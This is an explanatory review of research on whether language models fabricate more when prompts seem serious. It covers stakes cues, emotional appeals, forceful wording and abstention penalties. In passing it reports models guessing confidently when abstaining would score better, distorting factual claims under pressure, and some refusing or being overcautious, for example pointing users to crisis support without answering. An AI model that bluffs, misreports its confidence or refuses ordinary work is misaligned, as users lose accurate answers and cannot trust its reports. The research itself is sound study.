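# Do language models make up more when the setting seems to call for a serious answer?

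## What counts as making things up, and what makes a setting seem serious?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write by predicting one piece of text after another. They sometimes produce a court case, reference, drug dose or date that matches nothing real. Most people call this hallucination. Lawyers have filed briefs that cite such cases, which raises the question of whether models make up more when the setting seems serious. This is hard to test because "making things up" and "serious" are both vague.

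In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models, with no added context or web search, for the title of OpenAI computer scientist Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o gave a title about boosting and online algorithms, dated 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong.

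A university administrator might instead want the same fact for an official memo to an appointments committee, with the title, institution, year and supervisor of each degree and a reference for every entry. The model has no more information than before, but now a committee will rely on the answer, and the memo has to be formal and has a dozen blanks to fill. The model might reply that it does not know the title, or it might supply a title, a supervisor and a library reference.

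### Fabrication, error, adoption and guesswork

A fabrication is a specific detail (a name, number, quotation, case, reference or software package) that a model produces itself, with no basis in fact or in the material the user supplied. The three dissertation titles are clear examples.

An ordinary error gets a real thing wrong. To tell errors from fabrications in computer code, *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) proposes asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the program without changing what it depends on. A sorting routine with a boundary off by one is an error, since the algorithm exists and the repair is small. A program that imports a module nobody ever published is a fabrication, because no debugger could make it work without changing that dependency.

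Outside code, the line between getting a fact wrong and making something up is less clear, which affects how to read hallucination rates. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) sorts 59 audit entries that experts confirmed as hallucinations in answers about European heart guidelines. Wrong numeric thresholds made up 42.4% of them, mistakes in the strength or logic of a recommendation 23.7%, and fabricated attributions 10.2%. A single hallucination rate for that system would mostly measure misstatements of real advice. Classification schemes such as *HAD* (2025) and Cossio's *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separate wrong facts from invented entities, but many published rates combine them.

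Adoption is a separate category, in which the model repeats or elaborates a falsehood that someone else put into the prompt or a document. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) first checked that models usually picked the right emergency procedure for a stab wound to the chest unaided, then gave them documents that recommended the wrong one. They call it silent adoption when a model follows such a document without comment, and flagged adoption when it points out the conflict but follows the document anyway.

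*AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) audited the answers of AI agents, which are models that can search and use tools, and its finance cases include both adoption and fabrication. One agent adopted an error when it wrote that inflation averaged roughly 3% from 1915 to 1970. It had copied the figure from some reading notes, but the book behind the notes gives about 2.5%. Another agent fabricated a figure when it wrote that shares in the toy company Pop Mart were up 16.6% for the year. None of its sources gave that figure, and the data it had just retrieved implied a fall of about 17%.

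Researchers disagree about whether a wrong answer counts as a hallucination when the model says it is unsure. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, treat a wrong answer with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis and reserve the word hallucination for confident errors. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, favor the same restriction, but found that only 35% of the papers they audited define the term that way. Of 24 authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 said they had done so in their own work. Dasu and colleagues, by contrast, count a hallucination even if the model warns that a package may not exist before writing code with it. If a formal setting made models add caveats and changed nothing else, the hallucination rate would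 fall under the first definition but not under Dasu and colleagues' definition.

Kim and colleagues also reworded questions that models had got wrong, without adding information, and the models then got some of them right. The models had learned the facts needed for those questions, but the phrasing determined whether they answered correctly. A serious setting could plausibly matter in such cases. It can't supply a fact that the model never learned, though it might still affect whether the model responds with "I don't know".

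### Five cues that usually arrive together

The imaginary memo differs from the casual question in several ways at once.

- It contains a stakes cue, meaning anything in the prompt that says or implies that a wrong answer would be costly.
- It has a formal register, the style of language that belongs to a setting such as a legal brief or a hospital note.
- It carries a prestige cue, a sign of high standing such as a famous journal, a senior court or an official body.
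- It belongs to a professional subject. Here that is academic administration; in the cases people worry about, it is usually law or medicine.
- It makes a demand for specifics, through a request or format that leaves places to fill with exact details. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of models in longer conversations, builds this in: its standard instructions require inline citations.

If the memo contained more made-up material than the casual answer, nobody could tell which of these was responsible. An experiment has to ask the same question each time and change only one of them.

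Luo and colleagues come close to isolating stakes. They call stakes high when a defined audience will receive the text through an authoritative channel and rely on it as vetted. One request is for help expanding personal study notes on chest trauma, and another is for help updating an emergency department's resuscitation protocol for the same injury. The document below the request is identical in both. This is a good design, but protocols are formal, official and detailed, so changing that one phrase also raises the register and prestige somewhat, and perhaps the demand for specifics.

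The features that make a document seem serious are harder to separate in their documents, which present the same false claim as a LinkedIn post, an encyclopaedia-style article and a formal paper. In the example they print, the post is 120 words long, while the article is 581 words long and has numbered references. A model that treats the two differently may be responding to the tone, the references or the amount of detail. The post also carries a trauma surgeon's byline, which gives the casual version a little prestige.

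*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measured formality in models' answers using features such as the share of Latin-derived words, and found that prompts with no particular context drew fairly formal prose. A "neutral" prompt is therefore not a casual one. If a formal prompt shows no effect against a neutral baseline, the baseline may already have been formal.

Data from ordinary use can't settle the matter either. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) discusses an analysis of 369,837 real queries in which questions with missing information were associated with more hallucination. It objects that such a study can't show how much error the missing information causes on the same question. The same objection applies to seriousness. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested systems that look up legal texts before answering, and found that questions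 typical of legal experts generally led to fewer hallucinations than questions typical of citizens. Expert wording may help, but the experts' questions were also different questions and may have been easier to answer from the texts.

### How models learn to answer

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of books, web pages, code and other documents. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues documents and has no particular habit of answering questions. If a user gives it the opening of a legal brief, it will continue in the style of a brief, including citations.

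Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Pretraining could lead models to make up more in serious settings because formal documents are full of exact details, and post-training could do the same because raters may like answers that look complete.

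A model can also decline to answer or say that it does not know, which researchers call abstention. Whether it abstains at the right moments depends partly on calibration, the match between how confident it is and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues compare this with weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain. But good calibration is not enough for good abstention. Yona and colleagues point out that a model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence does not show which answers are wrong.

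Yona and colleagues simulated a model whose confidence scores separate right from wrong answers about as well as published methods do. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. A model that becomes more cautious because the setting seems serious will probably withhold many correct answers too.

### How studies count

A hallucination rate is the share of outputs or claims that a study judged false or ungrounded. Whether a study counts outputs or claims is especially important here.

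Suppose a model invents 10% of the specifics it gives, each independently of the others. A casual answer with 3 specifics has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of containing at least one invention, and a memo with 20 specifics has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰). The average number of inventions rises from 0.3 to 2. Both increases come from the larger number of specifics, not from a change in the model's honesty.

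The same arithmetic can hide an improvement. If the serious setting halved the share of specifics that the model invented, to 5%, then 64% of memos would still contain an invention. For memos to contain inventions no more often than casual answers do, the rate per specific would have to fall to about 1.6%.

Real systems show the same pattern. When Zhou and colleagues sorted the answers of one model, Kimi K3, by the number of claims in them, the share of answers with at least one unconfirmed claim rose from 43% in the shortest quarter to 81% in the longest, while the share of claims that were unconfirmed stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%. Two systems can also have the same share of answers with hallucinations but different shares of hallucinated claims. Two agents in the same study each had a hallucination in 41.7% of answers. The one running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made about 127 claims per answer,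 of which 0.62% were hallucinated, and DuMate made about 39, of which 2.38% were. Das and colleagues found a similar tie between two legal systems. Both had hallucinations in 20.1% of answers, but 3.4% of one system's claims were hallucinated, compared with 1.5% of the other's.

Treating errors as independent is a simplification. If each claim had an independent 0.62% chance of being wrong, about 55% of answers of average length (127 claims) would contain at least one error. The observed figure is lower, partly because errors cluster in the same answers. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), 12 of 40 answers to questions about documents contained a hallucination, and the affected answers from Google's Gemini averaged four each. It is unclear whether the clustering gets worse as an answer goes on. Earlier work found more hallucination among later claims, but *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge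 for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise. If there is one, it would affect long formal answers most.

Refusals cause the next problem. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested two models that knew equally much, in the sense that each gave an accurate description on 38.8% of questions. Llama-3.1-8B abstained on about 31% and Gemma-2-9B on under 3%. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides wrong answers by all questions, and also by the questions that the model answered. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, divide them by all the questions that the model failed to get right, abstentions included. The three formulas give quite different pictures of the same two models:

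| Wrong answers as a share of | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| questions the model answered | 43.6% | 60.2% |
| questions it did not get right | 49.0% | 95.9% |

If a cue that the stakes were high made a model refuse a random third of all questions, the first figure would drop by a third and the second would stay the same. Someone relying on the first figure would conclude that high stakes make models more truthful, while someone relying on the second would conclude that they have no effect.

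Human experts are slow, so most large studies use another model to judge which claims are false. These judges can agree closely with people. Dasu and colleagues report 94% agreement between their judge and human labels, and Zhou and colleagues report about 92% with financial experts. But judges can also make many mistakes. In the cardiology study, the automatic checks flagged 606 instances, of which 284 were true hallucinations and 235 were the checker's own errors. A judge that raises false alarms at a steady rate per claim will raise more of them on a 20-item memo than on a 3-item reply, which would look as if the model made up more in the serious setting. Unsupported claims can also be true. Zhou and colleagues found that, depending on the agent, between 43% and 91% of the claims with no support in the agent's own records turned out to be true.

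Questions with a false premise need separate handling. Dasu and colleagues built 270 programming requests that nobody could satisfy, many of them naming a package that does not exist, and added 91 solvable requests to catch models that refuse everything. Because the 270 have no correct solution, any attempt at one is ungrounded, and the judge doesn't have to decide whether a failure is a bug or an invention. But in most of these tests the user supplies the false name, so going along with it is adoption, even when the model adds inventions of its own. DeepSeek-V3.2, asked about a fictitious package, produced an install command, a set of options and a security tip. The resulting rate, 54% across 17 models, shows how readily models build on a false request, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they invent things when nobody has misled them.

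### Two predictions

One prediction is that seriousness makes models more careful. Luo and colleagues say that as the stakes rise, a risk-sensitive model should go along with a doubtful request less often and point out the problem more often. In the imaginary memo, such a model would mark more blanks "not known", hedge more, and invent a smaller share of the details it gives.

The rival prediction is that seriousness makes models supply more detail than they know. Kalai and colleagues describe a student who bluffs on a written exam by answering "September 30" when the honest answer was "sometime in autumn." In the weak version of this prediction, the memo contains more invented details only because it is longer and has more details overall. In the strong version, the share of details that are invented also rises, because the model runs out of things it knows and keeps adding details.

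The weak form could hold even if a model takes greater care in the serious setting. The model could invent a smaller share of its details in the memo than in the casual reply and still give the committee a larger number of invented details. Only a study that counts specific details, invented details and refusals separately can distinguish these possibilities.

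## Does telling a model that the answer matters change what it says?

Luo and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They gave models a document with an error and asked for help working it into either a personal note or an official text. Most other studies add a sentence to an exam question, such as a plea that the answer matters for the user's career, and count the correct answers. A few make the request more forceful and examine how that affects invented details or the use of words like "perhaps".

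### Personal notes and official texts

Luo and colleagues started with 150 questions on health, psychology and economics from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice exam questions. A screening model classified 142 as usable, meaning that at least one wrong answer could pass for the truth. Luo and colleagues then kept the 86 questions that all five of their models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro) could reliably answer, with each model correct at least 80% of the time on each question.

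For each question, a language model wrote up a wrong answer as a confident document. Separately, a model wrote two one-sentence requests to go with the document, with instructions to vary only the stakes. Only the high-stakes request involves an official channel and an audience relying on the text, so the low-stakes version could cause harm only if somebody later chose to act on it.

Luo and colleagues used a judge model to record whether each response did the task (compliance) and whether it pointed out that the document's central claim conflicted with the tested model's knowledge (conflict detection). Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 complied less often when the stakes were high, while the other three models showed little or no difference. Conflict detection was similar at both stakes levels, and GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 pointed out the conflict more often than the other models at each level.

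So an official destination made two of the five models more reluctant to do the task, but it did not generally make models more likely to tell the user what was wrong. Of the two reluctant models, Sonnet 5 tended to refuse, and was less likely to mention the problem when it did comply, while GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error as it went. Luo and colleagues read 74 refusals by hand and found that only 9 offered nothing beyond the refusal, and some included a corrected draft. GPT-5.4 and Qwen were much more likely to follow a refusal with a concrete alternative when the stakes were high.

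The plausibility of an error affected whether models caught it far more than the stakes did. Luo and colleagues had the five models rate how believable each document was. When the request was high-stakes, the models flagged nearly all of the least believable documents but only about a quarter of the most believable ones.

This experiment measures whether a model discloses an error that somebody else planted, not whether it makes things up. A model could pass on every planted error without adding a false detail of its own, or catch them all and then invent a reference to support its correction. The results only partly support the prediction that seriousness makes models careful. They come mainly from health questions, with the false claim in an encyclopaedia-style article, so the pattern might differ for other topics or kinds of text.

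Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *ContextAdapt*, found that stakes had a larger effect on a different kind of behavior. They gave 12 models dilemmas about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security, and compared the recommended actions with professional codes. The same professional rule applied to the low-stakes and high-stakes versions of each dilemma, but scores for appropriate action still differed by 10.3 points on average, with severe failures in particular places. Explicitly naming the profession, or making the model an advisor instead of the decision-maker, had little effect. So models do react to stakes even when they shouldn't, but this study didn't test whether they make up more facts.

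The way a prompt states the stakes may matter too. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) compares three ways of telling a model what is at stake and measures how often models distort information in tasks with tools. Stating incentives lowered the average rate from 36.7% to 32.5%. Showing the consequences raised distortion in about as many cases as it lowered it. Framing the task around a goal raised distortion more often than it lowered it, but the effect varied by subject, with more distortion in medical claims and less in album sales. If that pattern holds more widely, high stakes don't have a single effect on distortion.

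### "This is very important to my career"

In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether ending a prompt with an emotional appeal improves the answer, a technique they called EmotionPrompt. Their 11 appeals included "This is very important to my career", "You'd better be sure" and several that were plain encouragement. They tested the appeals on six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported relative improvements of 8% on 24 fairly simple tasks and 115% on 21 harder ones from a collection called BIG-Bench.

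The average gains in the same paper are much less impressive. On the harder tasks, where 0 means random guessing and 100 means a human expert, the six models averaged 10.16 without an appeal and 10.61 with one. Choosing the best appeal for each task after seeing the results raised the average to 11.92. Percentage gains are a poor guide at scores this low. Llama 2's score rose to 26 times its original value by gaining only 1.5 points, from 0.06 to 1.56. On the simpler tasks, without worked examples, the average rose from 51.65 to 51.98, and GPT-4's score fell by almost two points.

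Li and colleagues also ran a more direct test of false statements, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to draw out common falsehoods. The test scores each answer separately for truth and informativeness, and an answer that commits to nothing can still count as true. With the career sentence, ChatGPT's share of true answers rose from 75% to 83% and its share of informative answers from 53% to 66%. This is the paper's strongest evidence that an appeal to importance makes a model more accurate. The open model Vicuna-13B also seemed to improve, from 77% true to 97%, but its share of informative answers fell from 32% to zero, so it avoided falsehoods by giving no information.

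The appeals may have had a less welcome effect on tone. Li and colleagues had 106 people, mostly students, compare GPT-4's answers to 30 questions with and without the appeals. The readers generally preferred the answers with appeals, though Li and colleagues note that such ratings are highly subjective. In one of the two cases where the answer with the appeal did worse, it used "completely" and "will not" where the other answer used words like "generally" and "may even be". Li and colleagues suggest that stressing how serious a question is may lead models to use unambiguous language to settle the user's doubts. This is only one answer to one question, but it fits the rival prediction, since the model sounded more certain when the user said that the answer mattered.

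Later tests found little sign of the claimed gains in accuracy. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested nine versions of a prompt. One was a plain baseline and one added the career sentence. Others offered a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars, or threatened to report the model to HR, punch it or kick a puppy. The researchers tested five models, all now old, on 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. They asked each model every question 25 times with each version of the prompt.

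Five of the 40 comparisons with the baseline on the science questions were statistically significant. In one of them, the career sentence lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by 4 percentage points. The largest gain on either test was close to 10 points, for the same model on the engineering questions, when the prompt included a story about a mother who needs money for cancer treatment. No other model showed a similar gain. The two Gemini models scored poorly when given an email threatening to shut the model down, because they sometimes replied to the email and ignored the question. Accuracy on individual questions rose by as much as 36 points or fell by as much as 35, but Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which would happen.

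A more recent experiment on newer models also found no gain. In *Sticks and Stones*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Joshi, Sharma and colleagues ran 28,000 trials on five of that year's frontier models, using four reasoning tests. They used the same questions for every framing so that none would get easier ones. The models got 88.9% right with neutral wording. Scores under positive framings, such as praise, and negative ones, such as threats, differed by only 0.04 percentage points, and the margin of error rules out a gap much above 0.4 points. Both kinds of framing scored about 1.3 to 1.4 points below neutral wording, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. A later check with an irrelevant, unemotional sentence suggested that extra text of any kind may distract the model.

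Praise and threats are only loosely related to stakes, but the career sentence did no better. The more serious limitation is that these are mostly exam questions. GPQA and MMLU-Pro list the possible answers, so a model can get a question wrong by picking the wrong letter, without making up a case name or a dose. These tests do show that a plea does not generally get more knowledge out of a model. If a plea makes a model answer an open question more fully and confidently, these results give no reason to think that the extra detail comes from facts the model had learned but would otherwise have left out.

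### Worried and desperate users

When an answer matters a lot to people, they may sound frightened instead of saying what is at stake. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put short first-person remarks before questions from six tests of mathematics, medicine, reading and other subjects. The remarks expressed fear, sadness, anger, disgust, happiness or surprise; one volunteer wrote "I'm really worried about this medical situation." Most of the remarks barely changed accuracy. The main exception was a test of social reasoning, where they had larger effects, raising accuracy for some models and lowering it for others. On medical exam questions, changing "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" also made little difference.

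In a side experiment, Zhao and colleagues added a fearful sentence before grade-school math problems, and the accuracy of four models changed by between -1.3 and +0.1 points. When they instead paraphrased the problem itself to carry the fear, accuracy fell by 2.2 to 4.1 points. Rewriting a question can therefore lower accuracy more than the emotion in it does. A researcher who turns a casual question into a formal one might see more errors and blame the formality, when any rewrite would have had a similar effect.

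Zhao and colleagues scored only questions with a fixed right answer, and they say the effect might be stronger in open-ended writing. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this gap in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks before or after 1,664 test items, which gave 13,312 combinations. They included the desperate remarks to test whether urgency makes models take shortcuts or become too accommodating. They tested two small models, a Llama and a DeepSeek, each in three versions with different training.

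Emotional remarks made the models more honest but mostly less accurate on medical questions. On MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, they raised the honesty score in all six versions, by between 5 and 24 points. In the three Llama versions, desperate remarks raised it most. On open-ended medical reasoning, accuracy fell in five of the six versions. The original Llama dropped from 43% to 29%, but part of that drop came from excess caution rather than making things up, because the model sometimes directed users to crisis support without answering the medical question.

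TriviaQA is the most relevant part for fabrication because it asks for facts without offering a list of options, so a model that can't recall a name can invent one. Emotional remarks never improved recall there, and in one case they lowered it by 5 points. But the scoring only checks whether the right answer appears, so an invented name, a near miss and "I don't know" all count the same. The results therefore don't show whether emotional remarks led to more invented answers.

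### Forceful wording

A user can also insist on an answer without saying why it matters. This doesn't give the model a reason to abstain, as a numerical penalty for wrong answers does, or suggest a workplace setting, as a deadline or a manager's order does.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) came closer than the exam studies to counting fabrications in *Tone Matters*. They generated 600 images in which the one detail the prompt would ask about was missing or unreadable, such as the name on a badge or the time on a clock, so any specific name or time a model gave was invented. They showed the images to three small image-reading models, using five increasingly forceful prompts. The first asked whether the name was clearly visible, yes or no. The second asked the model to "please attempt" to transcribe it, the third to transcribe it accurately, and the fourth said that the model was required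 to provide it. The fifth demanded the name immediately, "without refusal, explanation, or deviation". Human annotators decided which answers contained an invention.

All three models invented far more at level 2 than at level 1, but their rates did not rise steadily after that. The rate fell between levels 2 and 3 for Qwen3-VL-8B, between levels 3 and 4 for Qwen2-VL-7B, and at level 5 for MiniCPM-V 2.6. In one printed example, a model read an illegible badge as "NATL GEOGRAPHIC" at level 3 and "NATURAL" at level 4, then declined at level 5 to give the name, citing privacy. In another, a model read an unreadable clock as about 10:10 at levels 3 and 4 and about 9:07 at level 5.

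The jump from level 1 to level 2 is hard to interpret. Level 1 is a yes-or-no question, so an answer to it doesn't call for a name that the model could invent. Level 2 adds a demand for specifics as well as a little pressure, and the demand could easily account for the whole jump. The level 5 prompts that Hong and colleagues print for clocks also contain a mistake, asking for the "name" on the clock instead of the time.

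Hong and colleagues think that harsh commands trigger the refusals that models learn in safety training. That fits the badge example and MiniCPM-V, which invented less under the harshest prompt. It explains the two Qwen models less well, because their fabrication rates fell at levels without hostile wording, and their inventions at level 5 were still specific and confident. The safer conclusion is that more forceful prompts don't reliably produce more fabrication, at least in these small models. None of the five prompts mentions the consequences of a wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of stakes.

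Pressure can also change the substance of a text. In *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), a test of statistical reports, harsh negative pressure changed a factual claim in 29 of 30 reports on data with a clear effect, against none of 30 with neutral wording. When the data were too weak to settle the matter, all 30 reports written under pressure to find a significant result instead declared too confidently that there was no effect. When an outside factor confounded the comparison, none of 120 reports changed a claim under any wording. The models had access to the data throughout, so they misread the data under pressure rather than making up details.

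Perhaps more often, a forceful prompt changes how sure an answer sounds. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a paper by a high school student, tested three lightweight models on 100 questions, each asked in three ways. One version invited caveats, one was the plain question, and one included the demand "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." A separate run of one of those models scored the hedging in each answer from 0 to 4. Hedging averaged 1.59 with the invitation, 0.83 with the plain question and 0.21 with the demand.

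Much of that is just the models following instructions. The gentle version asks for hedges and the forceful one forbids them, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of tone. Most of the change also came from questions of opinion, such as whether remote work is better than office work. On factual questions the score was only 0.07 with no added wording, so there was almost no hedging for the demand to remove. These questions were easy, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, and gave a model little reason to hedge. The study did not check whether answers were correct, so it can't show what a demand for certainty does when the model is guessing. Only one answer out of 900 objected to the instruction. In it, Claude Haiku 4.5 stated that eating meat is unethical, then added that leaving out the qualifiers had been misleading.

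*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that brief remarks of criticism or approval, and even irrelevant ones, consistently raised the confidence that models stated. The remarks also weakened the link between stated confidence and the models' internal probabilities, so a reader would have less reason to trust how sure a model said it was.

Hedges give readers a weak but real warning that an answer may be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, but only about a quarter of the wrong answers were hedged. If a forceful prompt removed those hedges and changed nothing else, the number of unhedged wrong answers would rise by about a third. The number of hallucinations, as Yona and colleagues define them, would also rise.

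## Do models hold back when a wrong answer costs more?

A user who says an answer matters hasn't said how careful the model should be. Researchers can specify this with a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and −L for a wrong answer. They can then measure how far a model falls short of the policy that earns the most points.

### The threshold rule

Suppose the model's answer has a chance p of being right. Answering gains 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so the average score for answering is

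p − L(1 − p).

Abstaining scores 0, so the model should answer only if this average is above 0. Rearranging gives p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for answering at 70% | Average score for answering at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| 100 | 99% | −29.3 | −4.05 |

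In the imaginary memo to the appointments committee, the model might have a 70% chance of naming the right supervisor. At L = 9, filling in a name would gain an average of 0.7 points from right answers and lose 2.7 from wrong ones, for a net loss of 2 points. The model should leave the name blank, even though its guess is probably right.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published version of their earlier paper, restates the same rule as a reward for abstaining. A wrong answer scores 0 and abstaining earns L/(1 + L) points, which is 0.9 when L is 9. The threshold is the same, and the prompt can state it directly as "abstain if you are less than 90% likely to be right".

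A model needs a good estimate of p to follow the rule exactly. But even a model with poor estimates can abstain more often as the penalty rises, and it should at least do that if it takes the stakes into account.

### Penalties from 1 to 100

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave this scoring rule to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. The models answered 1,319 grade-school math problems, 1,273 medical exam questions and 448 graduate-level science questions, once with no penalty and once each with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100. Every prompt allowed "I don't know" as a reply. The prompts with a penalty also included the points and an instruction to maximize expected reward.

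On the medical questions, no model abstained in about 70,000 answers. The models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong, and these rates hardly changed with the penalty. At a penalty of 25, a model that gets 6% wrong loses an average of 0.56 points per question, so even the best model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The abstention rate on the math problems also stayed near zero.

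On the science questions, which were harder, some models did abstain more when wrong answers were penalized. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them with no penalty and on 20.8% at a penalty of 100. DeepSeek-V3 went from 1.6% to 10.9%. Both still answered too often. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is 99% sure, and without a penalty none of the 11 models got more than about 74% of these questions right.

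In one math example, the problem gave one worker's raise but was vague about the other's. DeepSeek-V3 considered the penalty, noted the ambiguity and wrote that the safest reply was "I don't know", but then gave a combined salary of 99,076.92. Mohamadi and colleagues count this as wrong, although it is the correct total if both salaries rose by 40%. At a penalty of 100, one questionable marking like this cancels out 100 right answers, so scores on an easy test are weaker evidence than abstention rates, which don't depend on the answer key.

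The prompt's wording may also have discouraged abstention a little, because it told models to "provide an answer" that maximized the expected reward. Mohamadi and colleagues blame training that never rewards abstaining more than a wrong guess, and they then train models with the penalty built in.

### Stated doubts that models don't act on

A model might keep answering because it is overconfident. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) by asking ten models to state their confidence and choose whether to answer. They used penalties of up to 100 for wrong answers and three sets of questions, the hardest of which was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence and abstention rate both changed little.

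Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold rule to each model's own stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, the models' decisions matched the rule between 12% and 62% of the time. At these penalties, the rule is to answer only when confidence is at least 91%. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51%, yet its decisions matched the rule only 19% of the time.

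A model can have a high match without being cautious. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest match, at 62%, but it also stated 85% confidence on average, so the rule often required an answer. Its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 73 percentage points.

Telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. When Wang and colleagues applied the rule themselves, all ten models' scores improved but stayed below zero, the score for abstaining on everything. GPT-5-nano improved the most and ended up just below zero, probably because the rule made it abstain on nearly every question. The models therefore answered even when their stated confidence was low, and their stated confidence was often too high.

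### Some models do hold back more

Kalai and colleagues got a more encouraging result with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four models abstained more often as the threshold stated in the prompt rose. The thresholds were equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with no answer options.

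At a penalty of 1, each model scored higher when the prompt stated the rule than when the researchers applied the same penalty without mentioning it. Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero. They became more careful, but much less than the penalty called for.

Kalai and colleagues had each model answer the question twice and judge whether its answers agreed, and they counted a disagreement as an abstention. At a penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's score to 0.30, from 0.18 when it answered once, and it improved the other three models' scores too. The models could evidently detect some of their own guesses when they had two answers to compare, but they didn't hold those guesses back when they answered only once.

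These results are hard to reconcile with the flat abstention rates in the other two studies. Kalai and colleagues used different models and questions, and they stated the threshold outright, so the model didn't have to derive it from a penalty. Stating the threshold may not explain much, though, because they got similar results in a small test that used penalties instead.

### Confidence does affect abstention

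Although penalties had little effect, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that models do take their own uncertainty into account. The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. In the first round, the model had to pick one, and they measured its confidence from the probability it gave to its choice. In the second round, they added a fifth option, to abstain, and told the model that "It's better to be safe than sorry".

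GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions in the second round. Its confidence in the first round was about ten times as strong a predictor of abstention as question difficulty or the other factors the researchers tested. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model gave similar results. Kumaran and colleagues left out a Llama model because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

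Abstaining cut GPT-4o's wrong answers from 36.3% to 13.4% of all questions, but it also cut right answers from 63.7% to 30.0%. If the model had abstained on the same share of questions at random, it would have answered 15.8% wrong and 27.6% right. GPT-4o's confidence largely determined when it abstained, but this removed only slightly more errors than abstaining at random would have.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's confidence by altering its internal activity. They first recorded that activity on 25 questions where Gemma was confident and 25 where it was not, all of which it had answered correctly. They then added or subtracted the average difference between the two groups while Gemma worked through 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of the questions with the strongest push toward low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest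 push toward high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

This is good evidence that something in the model's internal activity controls whether it abstains, but it may not be confidence alone. Kumaran and colleagues sorted the questions by the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstain option, so the difference they added may have pushed the model directly toward or away from abstaining, as well as changing how sure it was of its answer.

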